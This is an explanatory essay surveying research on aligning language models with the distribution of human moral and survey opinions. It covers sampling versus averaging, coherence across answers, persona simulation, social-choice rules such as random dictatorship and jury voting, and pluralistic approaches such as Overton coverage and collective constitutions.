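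| Model's answers | Gap between means | Total variation | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 2 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 1.78 |
| Always 4 | 1.78 | 0.56 | 1.78 |
| 0 and 4, half the time each | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.33 |
| Every rating equally often | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.58 |
| Like the people, but 3 instead of 4 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Like the people, but 0 instead of 4 | 1.78 | 0.44 | 1.78 |

The model that always answers 2 is close to the people's mean but has the worst possible total variation distance. The last two rows show the weakness of total variation, which is no higher when a model replaces "extremely wrong" with "not at all wrong" than when it replaces it with the next rating down. Wasserstein distance is higher for the larger error, but using it requires assuming that the steps on the scale are equal.

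### Why training can reproduce the frequencies

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, so on a multiple-choice question it assigns one to each option. Developers usually train models to minimise *cross-entropy*. For every human answer in the data, the penalty is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to that answer. If *P* is the human distribution and *Q* the model's, the average penalty is

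$$-\sum_k P(k)\log Q(k) = -\sum_k P(k)\log P(k) + \sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The first term on the right depends only on the people, so training can't change it. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions are identical. The penalty is therefore lowest when the model's probabilities equal the human shares.

If 70% of people call a lie permissible, a model that gives this answer a probability of 70% has an average penalty of 0.61. The average rises to 0.76 if the model gives it a probability of 90%, and to 1.39 at 99%, because the penalty is then much larger whenever someone gives the other answer.

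Other training goals lead to different results with the same data. If developers reward a model each time it gives the same answer as a randomly chosen person, it scores best by always giving the most common answer. If they instead penalise the squared distance between its rating and that person's, it scores best by always giving the mean rating.

Developers don't need to calculate the share of people who give each answer before training. As Huang, Li and Shao (2026) explain in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, individual people's answers work as samples from the distribution, so a model can learn the shares from them. But the mathematics only describes the best possible result on the training questions, so developers would have to test how close a model gets on new ones.

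### How close models come

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to match the answers to OpinionQA, a set of 1,506 multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. Jo used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to choose the best version of the model and 15% to test it. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.22 for the original model. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on the test questions, so what the model learned carried over to questions it hadn't seen.

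Jo also got part of the improvement without training. Making the original model's answers more random by the same amount on every question reduced the average distance to 0.17. Choosing the best amount for each question reduced it to 0.11, but this requires knowing how people answered.

Training on one topic nearly always brought the model closer to people on other topics. Training on politics, for example, helped with questions about trust in institutions. But the model trained on opinions did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in almost all of the subjects Jo reports. Both tasks involve choosing a letter, and Jo suspects that learning to spread its choices lowered the probability the model gave to the correct answer. Its stories and jokes didn't noticeably change. In a separate experiment, Jo trained the model on short answers from the game show *Family Feud*, and this version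 broke off about a third of its stories early and often left out the punchline of a joke. Larger models may not have the same side effects.

Larger models also seem to know a good deal about human disagreement already. In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments—With the Right Prompts*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared asking a model the same question 500 times and counting its answers with asking it once to estimate what proportion of people would choose each answer. They used 144 moral scenarios that 727 Americans had rated from −4 to 4, and 36 questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries. The table shows total variation distances from the human answers, with the countries pooled for family values.

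| | Asked 500 times | Asked for proportions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, moral scenarios | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Qwen-3-32B, moral scenarios | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4.1, family values | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, family values | 0.55 | 0.24 |

Asking for proportions worked much better for three of the four models. Qwen gave usable proportions for only 81 of the 144 scenarios, and asking it for a mean and a standard deviation worked better.

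The comparison on the moral scenarios isn't entirely fair, because the repeated question asked for the model's own rating, while the other question asked about human participants. Giving the same moral opinion 500 times doesn't show a mistake about what other people think. The family values questions are better evidence because the repeated prompt told the model to answer as a randomly selected participant, and its answers were still far too uniform. Dillion and colleagues also caution that their results may not extend to the advice models give or the decisions they make.

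### Contested dilemmas

Matching the distribution matters most where people disagree, which is also where models have done worst. For *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025), Russo, Röttger and colleagues collected 1,618 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. They had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the posts so that models would be less likely to recognise them. They then asked ten models, all now outdated, to judge each dilemma as many times as people had, and compared the models' share of "acceptable" verdicts with the human share.

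The average gap was about 25 percentage points for the GPT models and 22 for a panel of different models. The gap was small when at least 90% of commenters agreed. When commenters split almost evenly, it rose to about 34 points for the GPT models and 30 for the panel. The models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable".

Arithmetic explains some of this pattern. A model that always gives the majority's answer is off by 5 percentage points when 95% of people agree and by 45 points when 55% do. Any model that gives the same answer every time will therefore look worse on contested dilemmas, even if its answer always matches the majority's.

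The reasons models gave are harder to explain this way. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in people's and models' explanations into 60 categories. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but 35.2% of people's. Autonomy accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's.

To reduce both gaps, Russo and colleagues told the model to judge by a few values, drawn at random for each reply according to how often people mention them when discussing the topic. This cut the average gap in verdicts from 22 points to 8, and from 31 to 5 on the most contested dilemmas. The value frequencies came from comments on the same set of dilemmas, so the method may do less well on new ones. Still, the result suggests that models can give a more human range of verdicts if something other than chance varies between replies.

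### Indecision and changes of context

People can also be undecided, which is different from disagreeing with each other. Half of a group might be sure that one patient should get a kidney and the other half sure that another should, or they might all be equally undecided and each flip a coin. In both cases, each patient gets the kidney half the time over many decisions.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and models chose between two patients who differed in age, drinking habits or number of dependants. Across 14 cases, an average of 17.3% of people's choices went to the less popular patient. Each model answered all the cases 60 times, and 0.2% to 6.2% of its choices, depending on the model, went to the patient it chose less often. When flipping a coin was also an option, people used it across most of the cases and models hardly ever did.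 Rewording the option, for example as "Both patients deserve the kidney", changed little for most models.

They then trained four open models on 30 decisions from each of 132 people and tested them on ten further decisions from the same people. Training raised the accuracy of the best model, Qwen-3-14B, from 58% to 77%, about as good as a simple decision tree fitted to the same data. With the coin flip as an option, its accuracy rose from 45% to 66%. The trained models did flip coins, but over 60% of their flips were in cases where the person hadn't flipped, and they missed over 75% of people's flips.

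Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models hadn't learned when indecision is appropriate. But these figures measure predictions about individuals, and a model could do badly on them even if it gave each answer exactly as often as people do. Suppose that in every case, 20% of people flip a coin. A model that also flips 20% of the time matches the distribution exactly, but 80% of its flips will be for people who made a choice.

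A model that matches the frequencies of human answers on a fixed list of cases may stop matching them when the details change. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, took dilemmas about breaking a moral rule and added information about the consequences, emotional descriptions of suffering, or a close relationship, such as smuggling medicine for one's own child instead of a stranger. In a survey of 132 people on 20 dilemmas, relationships had the largest effect, raising support for breaking the rule by about 12 percentage points, and consequences had the smallest, at about 8 points. For most of the 22 models tested, consequences had the largest effect.

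Agreement on the original dilemmas poorly predicted how a model would respond to such changes. OpenHermes-2.5-Mistral-7B matched people's overall position on only 35% of the original dilemmas, but its shifts in response to emotional descriptions correlated with people's at 0.61. Claude Sonnet 4.5 matched people on 50%, but its shifts correlated with theirs at only 0.20. Twenty dilemmas are too few to estimate these correlations precisely, but enough to show that developers should test both agreement and shifts.

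### Matching every question but no person

Most of these comparisons test *marginal distributions*, the spread of answers to each question taken alone. A model can match all of these perfectly and still be wrong about the *joint distribution*, which is the spread of combinations of answers across people.

Suppose that a population consists of two equal blocs that give opposite answers to every yes-or-no question. Each question then splits 50-50, and a model that answers every question by flipping a coin matches all the marginal distributions. On *n* questions, it produces any particular combination of answers with a probability of 1/2 to the power *n*. Only two combinations belong to real people, so the probability of producing either one is

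$$2 \times \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^n = 2^{1-n}$$

The chance that the model's answers all come from the same side is 50% for two questions, about 6% for five, 0.2% for ten and about one in 537 million for thirty. The model's answers are unrepresentative because it keeps switching sides.

The answers can also be incoherent. In the example of the woman's lie, two thirds of people accept *p* (this lie prevents serious harm), two thirds accept *q* (such lies are permissible) and one third accept *r* (this lie is permissible). Everyone accepts *r* exactly when they accept both *p* and *q*, so none of them contradict themselves. A model that samples each answer separately has a 4/9 chance of accepting both premises, and then rejects the conclusion two thirds of the time. It has a 5/9 chance of rejecting at least one premise, and then accepts the conclusion one third of the time. The model therefore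 contradicts itself in 8/27 + 5/27, or about 48%, of conversations.

To detect such failures, researchers have to record which answers came from the same respondent. The Norwegian study of moral foundations put each question to the models in a new conversation, so it couldn't test for them. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber et al., 2026) compared models with people on the correlations between answers to 193 questions from the World Values Survey. A model trained on texts from particular groups came closer to people's distribution of answers to each question, while a model told to play members of those groups came slightly closer to the correlations. Neither reproduced the correlations well. But the study correlated the average answers of ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, and inferring from these averages which views go together in one person would be the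 ecological fallacy.

Huang and colleagues used individuals' answers instead. In one experiment, they trained Qwen3.5-9B on a European survey of values and tested it on 7,312 people from countries that weren't in the training data. The table shows the errors in answer frequencies, measured by a third distance measure called Jensen-Shannon divergence, and in Cronbach's alpha, which depends on how consistently people answer related questions.

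| How the model answers | Error in frequencies | Error in Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| Each question separately | 0.014 | 0.493 |
| In order, with its earlier answers in view | 0.045 | 0.089 |
| Whole questionnaires, reweighted | 0.014 | 0.028 |

Answering each question separately got the frequencies right but lost most of the consistency that real people show. Answering the questions in order restored much of that consistency but made the frequencies less accurate. The method in the last row combines two trained models. One estimates how often people choose each answer, and the other fills out complete questionnaires, basing each answer partly on its earlier ones. A program then selects some questionnaires more often than others until the overall frequencies match the first model's estimates. The program never changes an answer within a questionnaire, so each combination of answers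 stays intact.

### Sampling a whole person

The general fix is for the model to pick a person from the population at the start of a conversation and answer every question as that person would, instead of sampling each answer separately. If it picks from the three blocs equally often, it matches both the marginal and joint distributions for the woman's lie and never contradicts itself.

For questions that a survey has already asked, a developer can sample a real respondent's answers. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) explains that a standard statistical method, the Gaussian copula, can also generate artificial respondents whose answers have the right frequencies and correlations. A language model is useful mainly for questions these people haven't been asked, where it has to predict their answers from the information it has about them.

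Models tend to overdo this inference. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, gave models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real Americans and had them answer political surveys. Simulated people's opinions on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' health care, were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in their answers. The highest figures came from GPT-6.1 Sol, the most advanced model tested, so more capable models don't necessarily avoid the problem. Real voters often combine liberal and conservative positions, as Broockman found, but the simulated ones mostly followed the party line.

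Making the answers more random weakens the excessive correlations, but each simulated person then answers less consistently when a question is repeated. With Qwen, the usual remedies produced simulated people whose repeated answers were only 33% to 59% as reliable as those of real respondents asked again ten days later. Bang and colleagues instead gave each simulated person lasting traits: a level of interest in politics, priorities among basic values, and particular issues on which the person disagrees with their party. On one survey, this brought reliability to 95% of the human level and made correlations between unrelated issues close to those in human answers. The overall pattern of correlations still differed from the human pattern more than two samples of real people differed from each other.

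When a model answers questions one after another, its probabilities for each answer, given its other answers, may not fit any single joint distribution. *Can Model Answer Probabilities Represent Survey Populations?* (2026) applies this concern from statistics to simulated surveys, where asking the questions in a different order could produce a different population.

### Whether a model should answer as people do

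Even a perfect match may be a bad standard for a model's own conduct. Suppose that 3% of respondents say it is fine to torture a cat for fun. A perfectly matched model would say so to 3 in every 100 users who asked. Russo and colleagues point out that users often get a single reply, so these three would not know that 97% of people disagree. Some of the 3% may not have meant it, and the model would reproduce careless answers along with sincere ones.

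A developer could sensibly remove the cruel answers and match the rest, but how often people give an answer doesn't show whether it is cruel. A minority may be right, and some cruel practices have had majority support.

If a model's answers vary randomly, people can also get help with a harmful request by repeating it. If the model agrees 3% of the time, someone who asks 100 times in separate conversations has a 95% chance of getting help at least once, so matching people's answers to such requests has nearly the same effect as always saying yes.

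Sampling has other drawbacks when stakes are high. If people split 83 to 17 over which of two patients should get a kidney, a matched model recommends the less popular patient in 17% of such cases, so two hospitals with identical patients could get opposite advice. The matched model also agrees with a randomly chosen person only 72% of the time (0.83² + 0.17²), while a model that always follows the majority agrees 83% of the time. And if there is a right answer, sampling loses any advantage of asking a crowd, because a sampled answer is only as likely to be right as one randomly chosen person's.

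A lottery that gives each patient the same chance can be a fair way to choose between patients with equal claims, and people who opt for a coin flip may think so. Sampling from people's answers instead gives one patient an 83% chance and the other 17%, reflecting how many respondents favoured each.

### Choosing one person at random

The best argument for sampling is that it is fair to the people whose views count. On a single question, giving each answer as often as people do is the same as picking a person at random and doing what that person wants. Social choice theorists call this *random dictatorship*. Everyone has the same chance of deciding, so a group that makes up 30% of the population gets its way in 30% of disputes on average, instead of the smaller share that Feffer and colleagues found under averaging.

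Random dictatorship also gives nobody a reason to misreport their views. A person's report matters only if the lottery picks them, and then an honest report gets them exactly what they want. In 1977 the philosopher Allan Gibbard proved that when a group chooses among three or more options based on people's rankings, random dictatorship is the only method that never rewards dishonesty and always picks an option if everyone ranks it first. The lottery may give some people a greater chance of being picked than others.

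Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, extend the idea to models that make many decisions. They show that random dictatorship still respects unanimity and gives people no reason to misreport their views if each person's utility is a weighted sum of known features of the outcomes, as in the voting system for self-driving cars. They also prove that, under this assumption, one fixed model can match the lottery's average effect on everyone's welfare, exactly or arbitrarily closely. A developer therefore doesn't have to draw one person at random and build the whole model around that person's views. Such a draw would be fair beforehand but could leave everybody with an extremist's model.

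The main drawback of random dictatorship is that it ignores second choices. In the assisted dying example, half of the people most want the chatbot to answer "permissible" and half most want it to answer "wrong". If everyone values their favourite answer at 1, the opposite answer at 0 and an even-handed answer at 0.9, the lottery gives people 0.5 on average because it never picks the even-handed answer. The loss can be much greater when views are more varied. With 100 people who each have a different favourite and value everyone else's at 0, the lottery gives an average of 0.01, even if a compromise worth 0.9 to everyone is available.

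Developers also can't carry out the lottery with ordinary preference data. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) shows that different populations can produce identical pairwise comparisons. Suppose half of one population ranks the answers "permissible", "both sides", "wrong", and the other half ranks them in reverse. In a second population, half rank them "both sides", "permissible", "wrong", and the other half rank them in reverse. Every comparison splits 50-50 in both populations, but the lottery should never pick "both sides" in the first and should pick it half the time in the second. To tell the populations apart, developers would have to ask people for their favourite answer or collect several comparisons from each person.

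### Simulating, advising and acting

A model used to simulate a population should match the distribution of human answers. A researcher who tries out a questionnaire on simulated respondents needs cruel, careless and unpopular answers at their true rates, and a model that leaves them out misrepresents the population. Dickerson and colleagues argue that comparing a single model with a whole population is appropriate in settings where one system answers many times. That justifies measuring the difference between the model's answers and the population's, but it doesn't show that a model giving recommendations should remove that difference.

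Someone who asks for advice usually wants help with one decision. If the woman asks whether she was wrong to lie to her friend's former husband, a model that samples its reply gives her one side's verdict, picked by chance. A model that can estimate the distribution could instead report that people disagree, roughly how many take each side, and why. Dillion and colleagues suggest using estimates this way so that a contested view doesn't look like the only reasonable one. The model doesn't need to randomize its reply to do this. It does need an accurate estimate, and even an accurate one doesn't show which side is right.

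A model that acts can't answer with percentages. When the colleague asks about the secret job search, the chatbot has to refuse, reveal the secret or lie, and whoever trusted it with the secret needs to know in advance which it will do. An estimate of human disagreement is still useful, because it can show which decisions a model shouldn't make alone. Dickerson and colleagues note that indecision can signal a need for further deliberation. If people are deeply divided over two patients, a hospital has good reason to have its staff discuss the case, but the staff wouldn't see that division if a model drew its recommendation at random.

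## Representing several moral views instead of one

A model can describe people's moral disagreements, or argue from whichever view a user wants to explore, instead of averaging the views or drawing one at random. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) names these two aims. Under *Overton pluralism*, a model gives all the reasonable answers to a question, usually combined in one response. (The "Overton window" is the range of opinions that are acceptable in public debate.) Under *steerable pluralism*, a model faithfully adopts a particular perspective when asked.

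### What the user receives

Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether assisted dying is wrong. It could respond in several ways:

| Kind of response | What the chatbot writes |
|---|---|
| Noncommittal | This is a sensitive issue, and the answer depends on your values. |
| Overton | Some people think it is permissible because adults may decide how their own lives end. Others think it is always wrong to help kill an innocent person. Others accept it in principle but oppose legalising it, because old or disabled people might feel pressure to die. |
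| Steered to Catholic teaching | It is wrong, because life is a gift that we may not end, although patients may refuse burdensome treatment. |
| Steered to utilitarianism | It is permissible if it prevents more suffering than it causes, including any distress to relatives. |

Each view in the last three rows has real supporters, and one person could hold it consistently. The Overton response doesn't contradict itself, because it attributes the conflicting views to different people. Both forms of pluralism can therefore avoid unrepresentative and incoherent answers, but they leave the user to decide.

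Someone still has to decide which views to include. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The first test requires developers to judge the evidence for moral claims themselves, which surveys were supposed to make unnecessary. Under the second, any prejudice counts as reasonable if enough people share it. Steering a model toward a requested perspective raises the same problem, since a model that adopted every perspective on request would defend torturing cats for fun.

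Neither form determines what the AI should do when only one action is possible. When the colleague asks the shared chatbot about the secret job search, it must choose between refusing to answer, revealing the secret and lying. Steering doesn't help, because the woman looking for a job would steer it towards secrecy and her colleague towards openness.

### Measuring how many views a response covers

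*Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs* (Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured Overton pluralism by asking people whether they felt represented. Its sample of 1,208 Americans matched the population on age, gender, ethnicity and party. Each participant answered three of 60 questions in their own words, voted on other participants' answers, and rated from 1 to 5 how well each of eight models' responses represented their view.

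The researchers grouped people who had voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint. A response covers a viewpoint if that group's average rating is at least 4, "mostly represented". If *W* is the set of viewpoints on a question, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of viewpoints in } W \text{ that the response covers}}{|W|}$$

A model's OvertonScore is its average coverage across all questions. A weighted version counts each viewpoint in proportion to how many people hold it. On gun control, for example, the method found six viewpoints. A response that covered only support for stricter laws (61% of participants) and a mixed position (5%) would score 2/6, or 0.33, without weights and 0.66 with them.

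| | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the eight models | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Covering one viewpoint per question | 0.17 | – |
| Covering only the largest viewpoint | – | 0.52 |
| Covering every viewpoint that any of the eight models covered | 0.69 | 0.77 |

On the weighted measure, only one of the eight models, DeepSeek V3, did better than a response that satisfied just the largest group. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that large groups are harder to satisfy because people who share a view may still disagree about whether a response represents it. All eight models are now outdated.

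The measure relies on averages. If half of a group rates a response 5 and the other half rates it 3, the response counts as covering the group's view, although half the group feels only partly represented. The sample also limits which views can appear. About 60 people answered each question, so the mixed position on gun control represents about three of them. A view held by 1% of the population would be missing from more than half of random samples of 60 people.

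Developers can train a model to cover more perspectives in its responses. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a small Qwen model prompted for several views covered an average of 23% of the perspectives on questions with five listed, and 14% on questions with ten. Training raised these averages to 41% and 24%. Another language model scored the responses by checking whether they expressed each perspective. *PERSPECTRA* (2026) found that models are prone to overestimating how many distinct viewpoints a text contains, so a response might get credit for two views when it only puts one view in two ways.

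### Measuring whether steering works

A model can change its answers a lot when someone steers it and still misrepresent the group it is supposed to speak for. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* therefore compares the model with people from that group, before and after steering:

$$\Delta_g = D(P_0, P_H^g) - D(P_{s=g}, P_H^g)$$

Here *D* is a distance such as total variation, and the three distributions are the model's default answers (*P*₀), its answers when steered to group *g*, and the group's own answers (subscript *H*). A positive result means steering brought the model's answers closer to the group's.

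Suppose 80% of a religious group thinks assisted dying is wrong, and the model gives that answer 40% of the time by default. If the steered model gives it every time, its distance from the group falls from 0.4 to 0.2, which counts as an improvement even though the model now never gives the view of the fifth of the group that disagrees. The paper also recommends checking that the effect holds after rewording, and that steering barely changes answers to questions on which groups hardly differ. The second check would catch some stereotypes.

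A model can be steered towards a value without using any population's views. The Value Kaleidoscope dataset pairs 31,000 scenarios, such as stealing food to feed orphans, with values such as the right to life, and the model has to classify each value as supporting the action, opposing it or neither. *Exploring Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Steerable Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) uses this dataset, but it also allows the target to be the majority perspective of a demographic group. The majority is then still taken issue by issue, only within a smaller population. If the three blocs that disagreed about the woman's lie all belonged to one religion, a model steered to that religion's majority views would give contradictory answers.

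The reward models used in training may also be hard to steer. *EVALUESTEER* (2025) tested whether they follow a user's stated values and preferred style. By default, they leaned strongly towards secular values and preferred long, confident answers. When a user's values and preferred style favored different responses, the models tended to choose the one that matched the style. For example, a religious user who likes short answers might get a short secular one.

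### Letting a jury of reward models vote

If a model has to give one response, developers need a rule for choosing it, but the rule doesn't have to average. Freedman (2026), in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, keeps a separate reward model for each person and has these models vote. The method has three stages:

1. Developers collect comparisons from many people and learn a few scoring functions that everyone shares. Each person gets a list of weights *w*, which say how much each function matters to them. If *φ*(*y*) is the list of scores for response *y*, person *n*'s reward for it is *w*ₙ · *φ*(*y*).
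2. When a question comes in, the language model writes several candidate responses. A jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner.
3. As values change, developers ask new people a small number of questions and estimate only their weights. These people join the pool of jurors, and the shared functions stay the same.

Multiplying someone's weights by ten doesn't give that person more influence, because the jurors submit rankings. It would in Noothigattu and colleagues' system for self-driving cars, which averaged people's weights.

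Freedman compared four voting rules. Plurality picks the response with the most first-place votes. Instant runoff repeatedly removes the response with the fewest first-place votes and transfers those votes to each supporter's next choice. The other two are the Borda rule, which ordinary RLHF implicitly follows, and the Copeland rule. Freedman prefers instant runoff because near-duplicate responses don't change its result.

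For the test, Freedman invented people from three centuries, gave them moral profiles, and used the six foundations of the MFQ-2 as the scoring functions. Three quarters of the sixteenth-century people, for example, are "traditionalists", with average weights of 1.2 on authority and purity and −1.0 on equality. Most of the twenty-first-century people are "progressives", with average weights of 1.2 on care and equality and −0.6 on purity. Claude Opus 5 wrote ten responses to each of three questions, and two separate copies of it rated each response from −2 to 2 on how far it opposes or supports each foundation.

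One response opposes equal rights for women on the grounds that heaven set men over women. Its ratings are 0 for care, −2 for equality, 1 for proportionality, 1 for loyalty, 2 for authority and 1 for purity. Multiplying these ratings by a typical traditionalist's weights and adding the results gives a reward of 7.2, while a typical progressive's weights give −3.6. The weights actually used for each juror were estimated from 20 simulated comparisons, and they put 86% to 91% of pairs of responses in the right order.

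Freedman then drew 200 juries of 30, with ten people from each century. The table shows the most frequent winners.

| Question | Plurality and instant runoff | Borda and Copeland |
|---|---|---|
| Should women have the same rights as men? | No, God set men over women | Women have earned the vote through their war work |
| Should marriage be lifelong, between a man and a woman, with the husband as head? | Yes, he governs his home as a king governs a realm | Yes, but a good husband listens before he decides |
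| Should the state punish witches? | Yes | Yes |

When all 30 jurors came from one century, the four rules agreed in seven of nine cases, but with mixed juries they agreed only on the question about witches. The choice of rule therefore matters most when disagreement is greatest. On the first two questions, the Borda rule gave a more moderate answer than Freedman's preferred rule. Making the vote explicit therefore doesn't necessarily produce a better compromise than RLHF, but it does let outsiders see who voted for what.

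The answer about witches shows a weakness in the profiles. Juries of only twentieth-century people also usually voted to punish witches, under every rule, which poorly describes opinion in twentieth-century Europe or America. The simulated jurors have moral weights but no beliefs about whether witches exist. Freedman acknowledges that the profiles aren't based on historical data and that the winners chosen by single-century juries largely follow from the setup.

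Choosing jurors still involves aggregation, because someone must decide how much weight different people's views get. Giving each century ten seats sets those weights, and so does deciding how long past respondents stay in the pool. Freedman suggests keeping only respondents from the last *ω* surveys. If opinion moves by at most *δ* between surveys, the older jurors add at most (*ω* − 1)*δ*/2 to the jury's distance from current opinion. Keeping five surveys instead of one makes the jury larger but can add up to 2*δ* to that distance. The jury also can't choose a view that the language model never proposed.

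### Protecting the worst-served group

Another rule looks only at the group that does worst. If *u*(*y*) is how good a response *y* is for group *g* on average, the developer chooses

$$y^{*} = \underset{y}{\arg\max}\ \min_{g}\ u_g(y)$$

MaxMin-RLHF, which Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, applies this idea to preference training. Poole-Dayan and colleagues note that its evaluation didn't directly test whether the method represents different views better.

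The idea resembles a principle of the philosopher John Rawls, which *Justice After Identity* (Neuman, 2026) discusses in connection with language models. Rawls asked which principles people would choose for their society if they didn't know their own class, race, religion or talents. He argued that they would allow economic inequalities only if these benefit the least advantaged. Harsanyi imagined a similar choice, but concluded that someone who has an equal chance of being anyone, and who maximises expected utility, would choose whatever gives the highest average utility. Neuman points out that the choice depends on assumptions about risk and about comparing people's welfare, as well as on ignorance of one's identity.

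The rule's recommendation depends on whether developers measure changes in welfare or levels of welfare. In the college chatbot example, mentioning the Pell Grant lowers each high-income student's welfare by 1 unit and raises each low-income student's by 50. If developers count only these changes, high-income students do worst, at −1, so the rule favors leaving the grant out. But suppose high-income students are at 100 and low-income students at 0 without the mention. Mentioning the grant moves them to 99 and 50, which raises the minimum from 0 to 50, so the rule favors mentioning it. Comparisons between responses provide no evidence about these starting levels.

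The rule can also pick an answer with a much lower average value than the alternatives. Suppose the two equal camps on assisted dying each value their own answer at 1, the other camp's answer at 0 and an even-handed answer at 0.1. The rule picks the even-handed answer because its minimum value is 0.1, while the minimum for either camp's answer is 0. Yet the even-handed answer has an average value of only 0.1, compared with 0.5 for either camp's answer.

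Developers also have to decide what counts as a group. Since *u* is an average within each group, people who disagree with most of their group can still lose out. Dividing the population into smaller groups protects them, but if every person is a separate group, one person with extreme views can determine the outcome.

### Asking people which values are wiser

Voting on responses records what people prefer but not why. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) tried to collect the considerations behind people's choices. They define a value as a criterion that a person uses in choosing and cares about for its own sake. If someone is picking a restaurant to reconnect with a friend, "it is open" is only a practical requirement, whereas "it allows us to talk intimately" expresses a value.

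The procedure begins with a difficult request to a chatbot, such as a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asking what she should do. An interviewing chatbot asks each participant what a good reply should take into account and turns the answer into a short "values card". Participants then see two cards for the same situation and say whether one is wiser. The result is a *moral graph*, a network in which each link leads from a card to one that participants consider wiser in that situation.

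On abortion, slogans such as "pro-choice" and "follow your religious leader" conflict. But one card was about whether the reply helps the girl make her own choice without imposing another agenda, and another was about whether it helps her find people with more life experience. A single reply can do both. This is an advantage over surveys that collect only verdicts, although it works because the chatbot is giving advice. If the chatbot had to decide whether to book an appointment against her parents' wishes, the two cards might conflict. Klingefjord and colleagues accept that the method isn't well suited to situations where one side can win only if another loses.

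Klingefjord and colleagues tested the process with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three deliberately divisive requests. Afterwards, 89.1% of participants felt well represented by the process, and 89% thought the graph was fair even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although nobody had defined in advance who was an expert. The study evaluated only the process and left training a model on the graph for later work.

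Voting on which values are wiser is still a form of aggregation. If a majority decides each comparison, the links can form a cycle in which no card is the wisest. Asking participants which value is wiser, rather than which they prefer, also assumes that they can recognise wisdom. If most of them share a prejudice, it may rank highly in the graph.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025), by the three inventors of the moral graph and many co-authors, makes a broader case for recording the reasons behind people's preferences. Someone who puts a career ahead of relationships may be ambitious or may be giving in to social pressure, and a list of preferences looks the same either way. The paper argues that written principles don't solve this, because unstructured text doesn't separate values from slogans or show how one value supports another. It describes its own alternative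 as still mostly theoretical.

### Writing a constitution from people's reasons

Constitutional AI uses a written list of principles called a *constitution*. Researchers can infer these principles from people's choices between responses, but the same choice can have several explanations. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) discusses an example in which a user tells a chatbot about "a flurk in my glooben". Both responses politely ask what this means, and the annotator prefers the longer one. The annotator explains in writing that the shorter response seemed dismissive, but someone who saw only the choice would probably guess that the annotator likes detail.

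Bell and colleagues therefore used annotators' written reasons and, from another survey, general statements about how AI should behave. The general statements matter because people rarely complain about problems that a model already avoids. Only 2.5% of the reasons mentioned safety, compared with 10.7% of the general statements. A language model turned both kinds of text into principles, a program grouped similar ones, and the language model summarised each group. The final constitution had ten principles, five from each source.

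They showed 51 people this constitution and one inferred from choices alone:

| | Preferred the new one | Preferred the old one | Tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| For personal use | 41 | 10 | 0 |
| For governing AI in the United States | 40 | 10 | 1 |
| More morally grounded | 43 | 2 | 6 |
| More coherent | 25 | 9 | 16 |

The comparison doesn't show that reasons made the difference, because only the new constitution included principles from the general statements. All 70 comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness came from people who preferred the new constitution. A fairer test would add the same general principles to both constitutions.

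Another 50 people rated the principles one at a time and showed no clear preference for either set. Bell and colleagues conclude that how principles work together affects people's approval. Another possible explanation is that few people object to any of these principles alone, since the average rating for personal use was about 4.5 out of 5 for both sets. People are more likely to disagree about what a list leaves out, or about which principle should take priority when two conflict.

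The program keeps the principles that best predict annotators' choices, so a reason that influences only a minority will tend to score badly. For the general statements, it favours groups of principles with very similar wording as a rough substitute for consensus, but a few people can also word an unpopular idea similarly. Bell and colleagues call the result a candidate and say developers should check with the people affected before using it.

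### What developers have done with public input

In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on rules for a chatbot. Participants used Polis, an online platform for finding statements supported by groups that usually disagree. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project turned the results into a constitution and trained a model on it, a method they called Collective Constitutional AI.

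Polis scores a statement by multiplying the rates of agreement in each group. Suppose one group has 80% of the participants and another has 20%. If 90% of the large group and 30% of the small one accept a statement, it has 78% support overall but a score of only 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. A statement that 60% of each group accepts has less support overall but a higher score, 0.36. This gives a minority more influence than a simple vote would.

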